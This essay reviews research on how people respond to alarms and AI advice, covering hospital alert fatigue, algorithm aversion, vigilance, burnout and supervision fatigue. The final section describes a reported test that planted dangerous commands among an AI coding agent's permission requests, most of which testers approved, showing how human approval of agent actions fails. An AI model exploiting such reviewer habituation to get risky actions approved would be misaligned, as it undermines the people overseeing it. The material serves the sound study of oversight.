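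The findings most clearly weigh against general busyness as the cause. Matching and learned disbelief are still hard to tell apart, because both depend on whether past alerts were useful. A hospital could test which applies by removing repeated alerts and checking whether staff respond to more of the remaining ones immediately or only gradually, as trust returns.

### Overrides in hospitals

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to a 2006 review quoted by Ancker and colleagues. Many of these overrides are correct. For example, a doctor may override a drug-interaction alert knowing that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. In one hospital, retiring irrelevant alerts reduced pharmacists' override rate only from 93% to 86%.

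More recent evidence shows that a quick override can mean several things. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed their alerts, and one compared dismissing them to "whack-a-mole". Others recognised an alert by its title or colour, dismissed it within moments and did not feel fatigued. Some alerts were useful even though the doctor overrode them, because they prompted a moment's thought. A click log would record all of these as the same override.

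The doctors disliked alerts that appeared at the wrong time, such as a prompt to update a resuscitation plan when they had opened the chart for something else. Some became more careful after making a mistake but slipped back into clicking automatically. That sounds more like learned disbelief than anything in the New York data does. But Newton and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so the interviews show what alert fatigue can be like but don't establish how common each form is.

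Nurses face the same problem with continuous monitoring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Staff in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off because they had already found the burden unsustainable, much as somebody had used duct tape to silence the alarm on the Conrail locomotive.

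### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a poor hospital alarm is a model that Epic, an American maker of health-record software, sold to score patients' risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

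Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so its PPV was 12%. It missed the other 1,709 cases. The rarity of sepsis explains only part of the low PPV. A flag from the model roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas a flag from the invented invoice software multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. If the model's flags had also multiplied the odds by ten, its PPV would have been about 42%.

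Even a true alarm is of little use if the doctor already knows. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 flagged stays. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original model and found that its accuracy was close to chance when counting only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data generated because doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that buys such a system therefore needs to ask both how many of its alarms are true and how many come early enough to change what staff do.

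### Security operations centres

Security analysts, who watch a firm's computers for intrusions, have some of the heaviest alert loads of any office workers. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. The average team received 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said 83% were false.

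These numbers come from a company with an interest in the problem, and they are hard to take literally. If 17% of the alerts were true, the average team would face about 760 real ones every day. Few firms can be facing that many attacks, so the 760 presumably include repeated alerts about one event, or accurate alerts about harmless activity. The survey is better evidence that teams feel overwhelmed than of how often their detectors are wrong.

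Conklin and colleagues describe how this could happen on a submarine, where one sailor would watch a security display for nearly a thousand connected devices alongside other duties. A warning of hidden malware could appear in the same list as notices about printer firmware and disk space. The crew could not fix some faults at sea, and others would never clear because they were already in the system when it was installed. A sailor who learned that certain alerts never matter would usually be right to ignore them, but might then stop looking at the display altogether.

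Security teams increasingly use AI agents to investigate alerts first, and the agents write up their reasoning faster than analysts can review it. Conklin and colleagues propose a system that would show people fewer low-value alerts when they are busiest. On a submarine, it would estimate how busy they are from signals such as depth and nearby traffic. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether those signals predict how well people review alerts. They also recognise that hiding more alerts could make the operator complacent about whatever the system handles alone. Their design therefore keeps every hidden alert for later audit and regularly sends a sample back for human review. The sample would also let the team measure how many real threats the filter was hiding, which they could not learn by counting the alerts on the screen.

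## Rejection: why workers stop using AI that could help them

Workers ignore many alarms because most are false, but they also reject AI that is right more often than they are. Rejecting such help too often is called disuse, or under-reliance. Reduced acceptance is a looser term for any drop in people's willingness to use or follow a system, including a justified one.

The invoice clerk could reject the software in several ways. The clerk could never adopt it and keep choosing budget codes by hand, or could override it by reading the proposed code and entering a different one. The clerk could also use it for show, choosing a code first and then opening the recommendation only because the firm counts how many are opened. A usage report would reveal the coding by hand and a log of changes would reveal the overrides, but a clerk who used the software for show would look like a keen user.

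### People who saw an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to do better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) also describes a softer form, a general preference for human judgement without clear evidence about which is more accurate.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the strict form. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used data such as test scores and essay quality to forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off both they and the model were. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or none. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts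 or the model's for ten more students.

The model did better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% of whom had seen the model beat the human. Among people who saw the model win, the drop in willingness to bet on it was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it.

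Participants had expected far too much of the model. In the larger airline study, those with no experience of the task thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six, so some loss of confidence was justified. They also expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, though people managed about two. Across the studies, seeing the model's errors consistently lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study of four.

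People who saw only the model's errors learned nothing directly about their own, so their decision to reject the model is easy to defend. The same decision is harder to defend for people who saw both, though the mistake cost little in the student task. Betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38, out of a possible $10.

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people with this expectation treat any error as a sign that the system is basically inadequate, but blame a person's error on circumstances. This can't be the whole explanation, because even among participants who thought the model was more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Most people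 in both groups still bet on the model, so "aversion" here means a weaker preference for it, not a general refusal to use it.

### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. The measure was weight on advice:

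weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who first guesses 143 and moves to 153 has gone halfway to it, a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Participants also favoured the algorithm's advice when predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction study, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

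People can show algorithm appreciation in this sense and still rely on advice too little. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses of the man's weight, which was 164 pounds, so participants would have done best to adopt it almost entirely. Both groups relied on it too little, although the group that believed it came from an algorithm relied on it more.

Whether participants had seen the model make errors explains part of the conflict between the two papers. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's past results, and 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. Participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. People may therefore begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing mistakes.

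A more recent test suggests that seeing an algorithm make mistakes is not enough to make people reject its advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues report two preregistered studies in which feedback showed participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect. Participants still gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

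| Experiments | What people compared | Had they seen errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The model's forecasts or a human's, for every remaining case | Some had | Those who had seen the model err chose it less often |
| Logg and colleagues, photograph | Identical advice labelled as human or algorithmic | No | More weight on the algorithm |
| Darrah and colleagues | Identical advice with different labels | Yes | More weight on the algorithm |

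The remaining difference probably comes from the choice people were given. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants hand over all the remaining forecasts or none, while the other experiments let people move part of the way towards the advice and keep the final say. Staff who refuse to let software decide might likewise be quite willing to consult it.

Experts may also be more likely to discount useful advice from algorithms. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 70 American national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than 301 members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups differed in more than expertise, but the result gives firms a reason to doubt that their most experienced staff will make the best use of AI.

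### What the meta-analyses add

Preferences also depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the decision to be personal. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan.

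Someone who prefers a human because the AI seems less capable may be right, so the figure of 0.50 does not measure how irrational people are. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates reluctance based on beliefs about ability from reluctance based on a dislike of choosing algorithms at all. Better evidence about accuracy could change those beliefs but would do little to reduce the dislike.

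In the latest meta-analysis, of 95 articles, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) find that customers respond less favourably, on average, when firms introduce AI agents such as chatbots. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, estimate consumers' average aversion to AI at 0.21 standard deviations, but find that it had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. These findings apply only imperfectly to employees, because they often have to use whatever the firm buys.

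A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found no significant preference for human advice among people who only evaluated it, but a clear one among people who had to decide whether to follow it. This difference probably carries over to offices, so staff who rate a new tool highly after a demonstration may still hesitate to act on its recommendations.

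### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this hesitation in radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did. The predictions tended to improve diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsen them when it was uncertain.

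The researchers compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. The radiologists took some account of the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent of that reading, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the AI's prediction were entirely new information, it should multiply those odds by six, making them 6 to 4, or 60%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight would multiply the odds by only the square root of six, about 2.4, and arrive at 38%.

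But suppose the AI has mostly detected the same shadow the radiologist saw, so its prediction should only double the odds. The right answer is then 33%, but a radiologist who takes the prediction at face value gets 60%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make this one worse.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The Swedish screening trial divided the work this way to a small extent, using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read an examination.

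### How people lose trust and how slowly it returns

An early error can reduce trust more than a late one because a new user has little other evidence of the software's reliability. Suppose a clerk expects the software to be right nine times in ten, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen it process ten invoices. An error on the first invoice lowers her estimate from 90% to 82%, or 9 out of 11. If the error comes after 90 right answers, her estimate drops only from 99% to 98%.

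Two clerks who have seen the same 91 results, however, should reach the same estimate, whatever order they saw them in. If an early error still does lasting damage, the simplest explanation is that the clerk stops using the software and never sees the 90 right answers.

Studies disagree about whether early errors damage trust more than later ones. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that users are more likely to lose trust after an early error, even if the system is accurate afterwards, and generally forgive later errors. An experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance found that trust was higher when the error came early, but found no significant difference in how far people followed the advice. Trust may have been higher because people who saw the error early had more time to watch the system recover.

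A person who fails at simple sums will probably fail at harder ones, so an error on an easy task seems especially damning. That inference is much weaker for AI, because its abilities are so uneven. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed at something easy, and tests whether such errors also reduce use.

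In one experiment, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.16). Participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them fell more after errors on easy diagrams, so these errors may hurt a tool's reputation more than its use.

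The bids are also surprisingly insensitive to accuracy. If the new diagrams were like the old ones, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time would be worth 45 cents an attempt, and one that succeeds half the time would be worth 25. Participants had some reason to expect less success than in the demonstration, because they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams. But they bid 18 cents below that value for the better tool and only 4 cents below it for the worse one.

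Trust is slow to return after an error, partly for good reasons. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected people's trust and checking more strongly than its correct recommendations did. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because the more accurate people expect a system to be, the more correct answers it takes to offset an error. After one error, the clerk who expected 90% accuracy needs to see nine right answers in a row to return to that estimate, while a clerk who expected 99% needs to see 99.

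*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five answers whose confidence does not match their accuracy can lower trust over many later interactions, especially when the system is confident and wrong. When the mismatch affected only one type of input, people lost trust in the system's answers for that type, which is the specific trust that Lee and See recommended.

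Improving the system may not be enough to persuade people to use it again. Pareek et al. (2024) note that better accuracy often fails to restore trust to its earlier level and can help only if users can detect it. Users who lack the expertise to judge the answers may not notice the improvement, and neither will a clerk who has gone back to coding by hand and no longer sees the answers.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

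A worker can have good reason to avoid a system they believe is accurate, such as having to answer for its decisions without the power to change them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent*: six in healthcare, five in finance and five whose work was scheduled or otherwise directed by software.

The finance workers had to explain an automated system's loan decisions. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Another could not explain why the system had approved one of two friends in very similar circumstances and refused the other. Two described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters, circumstances the system gave the workers little opportunity to take into account. A more accurate system would wrongly refuse fewer people, but it would not help bankers explain the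 remaining refusals.

Workers with more freedom to ignore the system sometimes did so quietly. A crew member at a chain said that staff followed the scheduling software for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing as they liked. This is close to using the software for show, and a firm that looked only at the days after an inspection would think the software was a success. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

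Lack of authority can also make people comply. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that anyone who disagreed with the AI's recommendation had to explain why to the team, while anyone who agreed did not. The interviews show that these pressures exist, but 16 people are too few to establish how common they are. The examples of each kind of arrangement also came mostly from one industry, so industry might explain some of the differences.

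Professional identity, people's sense of what makes them good at their job, is harder to isolate as a cause. Logg and colleagues recount that clinicians were sceptical when the psychologist Paul Meehl showed in 1954 that simple formulas could predict better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model when it was competing against another person than when it was competing against them, and suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whose work the algorithm threatens to replace. Logg and colleagues' explanation is that people overrate their own judgement whatever they compare it with. Both explanations predict that experts will override the algorithm too often, so an override log can't be used to tell whether the cause is professional identity or ordinary overconfidence.

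Fear of losing one's job differs from both because better software can make the fear worse. A clerk who expects a successful trial to lead to job cuts has a reason to make it fail. In a survey of American workers by the Pew Research Center (2025), 52% were worried about how workplaces would use AI in future and 36% were hopeful. About a third expected AI to reduce their own job opportunities. *AI aversion or appreciation* found a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment, which fits this explanation, although such countries differ in many other ways.

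Workers may also reject a tool because they have to redo its work. Suppose a letter takes m minutes to write by hand, prompting the AI and checking its draft takes c minutes, and a share p of the drafts are so poor that the clerk has to start again. The tool saves time only if

c + p × m < m.

Suppose a clerk can write a letter by hand in 20 minutes, while prompting an AI tool and checking its draft takes 15. If every failed draft means writing the letter by hand anyway, the tool wastes time when more than a quarter of its drafts fail. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, each letter takes an average of 21 minutes. A clerk who abandons that tool may have noticed that it slows them down.

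Programmers often complain about such work. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, 66% were frustrated by AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. More distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), yet 84% used the tools or planned to. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, competes with chatbots, but it doesn't have an AI vendor's motive to exaggerate trust.

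Workers can therefore use AI despite distrusting it, or not use it for reasons other than distrust. Gallup reported in January 2026 that about half of American employees never used AI in their jobs. That half includes people who refuse to use it, people whose employers provide nothing suitable, and people who see no use for it in their work, so the share who refuse is at most about half and probably far lower.

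### When rejection is the right response

Researchers sometimes label every rejection of correct advice as aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) does this, and reports rates of 45.1% for the general public and 44.4% for a sample from West Point, the American military academy. Like a high rate of commission errors, these rates are not in themselves evidence of bias, because people may not have known the advice was correct, or might have rejected it from a person too.

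Workers are right to reject an AI tool when their own judgement is better on the cases in question, or when using the tool takes more time or money than it saves. An employer can test the first condition by having an auditor decide a sample of overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the worker. The auditor should then divide the results by type of case, because a clerk whose overrides were right half the time overall may have been right about most of the handwritten invoices and few of the typed ones.

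If some mistakes do far more harm than others, the employer should compare the losses instead of counting right answers. A clerk who makes ten unnecessary changes to budget codes but stops one large fraudulent payment has probably done well.

An override log doesn't cover staff who never opened the tool. For them, the employer could randomly assign similar batches of work to be done with and without it, and count all the time spent, including corrections. To detect use for show, the employer could ask staff to record their own answers to a sample of cases before they see the AI's. If their final answers never move towards the AI's, even when it is right and they are wrong, the tool isn't influencing them, however often they open it.

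These tests show whether rejection harms the firm, but not whether staff object to the advice or to its source. To find out, the employer could show staff unlabelled answers from colleagues and from the software, matched for accuracy. If staff accept the software's answers as readily as their colleagues', but reject them once they know the source, making the software more accurate is unlikely to change their minds. The employer would do better to ask staff what they expect to happen to them if they use the software, and whether they could correct its mistakes.

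## Fatigue from supervising AI

A worker who accepts an AI tool and intends to check its output may still check it badly after a few hours. People call this fatigue, a word that covers at least four problems with different causes. The invoice clerk might gradually stop noticing things while watching a screen for a rare warning. The clerk might feel drained after judging two hundred disputed charges, or get so used to an agent's permission requests that clicking "approve" becomes automatic. After a year of such work, the clerk might be exhausted before the workday begins.

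| Problem | What changes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | People detect fewer rare signals as a long watch goes on | Signals detected and false alarms in each part of the session |
| Exhaustion from too many judgements | Thinking becomes slower and takes more effort | Ratings of effort and fatigue |
| Approval fatigue | People scrutinise requests for permission less as the requests accumulate | Approval rates, and whether people stop a dangerous request planted among safe ones |
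| Burnout | Long-term stress leaves people emotionally exhausted or detached from their work | Questionnaires about feelings over months |

Approval fatigue is mostly habituation, a declining response to something that keeps recurring. A clerk can habituate to an agent's requests within half an hour without feeling tired. Writers often fail to distinguish habituation from tiredness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses "decision fatigue" for the way repeated requests make approval reflexive. Rest should help someone who is tired, but it may do nothing for someone who has learned that the requests are always harmless.

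### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines as the watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of the usual one. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later studies, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

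This curve is an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that it fits few individuals well, so a firm can't use it to decide exactly when a particular worker should stop.

A watcher can miss more signals either by becoming worse at telling signals from everything else or by becoming more reluctant to report one. Researchers separate these with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity as

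d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 80% of signals and 10% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. An hour later, the watcher reports 68% of signals and 5% of non-signals. The d′ is still about 2.1, so the watcher can see as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before speaking up. If false reports had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.75, a real loss of sensitivity.

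*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many experiments the decrement is this kind of shift in the criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that watching for signals is demanding and stressful. Psychologists had long assumed that it was undemanding and that people missed signals because they were under-stimulated. But people rate the workload as high, and higher still when the task demands more processing. They also become less engaged and more distressed, particularly when the task is difficult. Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance declines. A manager who moves someone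 from doing a job to watching a machine do it may therefore be giving them harder work, although it looks easier.

### Too little to do, or too much

Underload theories hold that monotony causes the vigilance decrement because the watcher gets bored and their attention drifts to other thoughts. Overload theories hold that constant watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Giving the watcher more to do should therefore help if the cause is monotony and do harm if it is overload.

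Experiments have supported both predictions. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, and others in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. In one experiment, performance declined when mental load was low or high but not when it was moderate, though a later study did not reproduce this. Early underload theories treated the watcher as merely under-aroused, so they had trouble explaining effort and stress. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* argues that later versions based on mind wandering avoid this problem.

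Some newer theories don't assume that capacity runs out. In one, people keep the same capacity but lose control over how they use it, so more of it goes to daydreaming. In another, people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing. The decrement would then be partly a loss of willingness, and a watcher might recover quickly if the task began to matter more. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance, but only briefly.

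Supervising AI can strain people by giving them too little to do, as when they watch an agent that rarely goes wrong, or too much, as when they review a constant stream of drafts. Extra duties might keep the watcher alert, but they would make the reviewer's work worse.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratory experiments, which make people keep a pointless watch. There is little evidence from real jobs to test this. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database but only four in real workplaces. They analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women.

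As experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not fall. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Most of the drop in callbacks was among women without cancer, so overall accuracy rose. The likely explanation is the same shift in criterion that laboratory studies find. The shift did little harm here because the experts had at first called back many women with only slight signs of disease.

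The English result shows that long hours of checking need not lead to more misses when skilled people control the speed of the work. A similar Norwegian study, however, found a small fall in the number of cancers detected. The English experts could also take a break when tired, so their result doesn't show that nobody tires. A person supervising a fast AI agent often lacks that control over the pace of the work.

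### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

This effect differs from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by looking away at the wrong moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in these searches the image stays visible until the viewer moves on. Trained radiologists and airport security staff also show the effect.

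Several explanations have some support. People may demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another possible cause, which is that people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button so quickly that they respond before they have taken in what they see. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention was the main cause. That would link the effect to underload.

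An AI system that removes most errors makes the remaining ones rare. In the fraud example, 2% of all invoices were fraudulent, but only about 0.2% of those that raised no alarm were (2 of 884). A clerk who checks a sample of the unflagged invoices is looking for fraud that is nine times rarer than it was before the firm bought the software.

A more accurate system can let fewer errors through even if the person checking it misses a larger share of its errors. If half of a system's outputs are wrong and the checker misses 7% of the errors, 35 errors get through per 1,000 outputs. If 1% are wrong and the checker misses 30%, only three get through. The rare-target effect still makes the human check less effective, so a firm shouldn't assume that a reviewer who caught nearly all the errors of a poor system will catch nearly all those of a good one.

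### "AI brain fry"

Most office workers who supervise AI read, compare and decide many times a day, rather than watch for an occasional signal. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) gave the resulting exhaustion its popular name in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. Their survey for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a survey that asked people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools, beyond their cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said yes, describing mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The rate ranged from about 9% among managers and leaders to 26% in marketing, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

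People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work involved little. This oversight could be quite ordinary. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of reading and interpreting text from a language model, as opposed to leaving an agent to do administrative tasks.

The design site Big Medium reports that burnout scores were 15% lower among people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks than among those who did not, but that these users did not have less mental fatigue. A clerk who no longer types in 300 amounts a day might well be happier in the job and still go home with a headache from checking the software's work.

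A one-time survey can show that many workers recognise the experience and that it is more common in some jobs than in others, but not that supervising AI caused it. Jobs with a lot of AI oversight may be harder in other ways, and someone having a bad week may rate everything as more demanding. Respondents also had to diagnose the cause of their own fatigue, and because the question used the word "ever", one bad afternoon counts the same as a daily problem. Without a similar question about meetings or spreadsheets, it is hard to know whether 14% is high.

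The researchers recommend reorganising work around AI, and BCG also sells advice on how to do that, which is a reason to want independent evidence but not to dismiss the answers. More importantly, the survey measured how people felt. Workers who reported brain fry thought they made more mistakes, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at finding the AI's mistakes.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment with programmers, provides stronger evidence that AI can add to mental work. Participants had to understand code, sometimes with an AI assistant. Using the assistant increased their workload, and familiarity with the programming language did not reduce the extra workload. The researchers attribute the increase to participants having to manage the assistant and compare its account with their own understanding, on top of the original task.

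Being accountable for AI output makes supervising it more tiring. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said they checked and justified AI output because they would have to answer for it. One who went through the results line by line said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." Such workers are tired partly because they have not become complacent. A firm could reduce their fatigue by persuading them to care less about errors, but that would not be an improvement.

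### Burnout among radiologists

The largest study of AI and burnout, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 6,726 radiologists in Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023 with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. The inventory's 22 items cover emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a detached attitude to the people one serves) and a sense of accomplishment. The researchers counted radiologists as burnt out if they scored at least 27 for exhaustion or at least 10 for depersonalization.

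By this definition, 42.9% of the radiologists who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images were burnt out, compared with 37.3% of the others. But the AI users worked longer hours and read more images, a median of 131 a day compared with 100. When the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the figures became 40.9% and 38.6%, less than half the original gap. The remaining difference came almost entirely from emotional exhaustion.

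Liu and colleagues estimated that radiologists who used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout. In a separate analysis, the odds were 17% higher for regular users and 39% higher for consistent ones. The odds would rise with use if AI contributed to burnout, but also if the most overworked radiologists turned to AI most often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout may lead to AI use rather than the reverse.

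The association was much stronger among radiologists with a low acceptance of AI, a measure that combined their knowledge, confidence, attitude and willingness to use it. In this group, consistent use was associated with 2.5 times the odds of burnout (margin of error 1.3 to 4.7). Having to use a tool they dislike may wear people out, but people who are already burnt out may also be more likely to dislike new tools.

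Even if AI caused the whole adjusted gap, it would account for little of the burnout in these hospitals, since nearly 39% of the radiologists who seldom or never used AI were burnt out. The result also doesn't contradict the BCG survey, which linked lower burnout to replacing routine tasks. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that AI can shorten a radiologist's reading time when an image is normal and lengthen it when the image is abnormal.

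### Approving what an agent does

A person can answer an agent's request with a click, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that judging the request properly takes expertise in the task, knowledge of the earlier steps and an eye for unintended results.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people supervise AI. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code and asks permission for some of its actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

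The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but it explains very little of the failure. If all testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved about 870. Whatever led most testers to approve a dangerous command was already present near the start of the session.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is also between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the beginning. To show that individuals became less careful, Anthropic would have had to place the command at random points in sessions of equal length, or plant several in each session.

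If the decline is real, tiredness, habituation or a sensible inference from experience could explain it. For example, a tester might start out expecting one request in 20 to be dangerous, as confidently as if they had based that estimate on 20 earlier requests. After 50 harmless requests, the estimate falls to one in 70. By the checking rule, reading each request might have been worthwhile at the start but not by then, even for a tester who isn't tired.

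Experiments could distinguish these explanations. If people are tired, a break should restore their scrutiny. If they have habituated to a box on the screen, changing its appearance should help even without a break. If they have learned that danger is rare, neither change should help much, but seeing dangerous requests a little more often should. Anthropic's test did not make these comparisons, so it can't show which explanation is right.

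Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which counts against general exhaustion. People worn out by supervision would presumably approve the plans too. Plans are rarer than permission requests, and users can judge them against what they wanted, so users may well be saving their attention for plans, where it is most useful.

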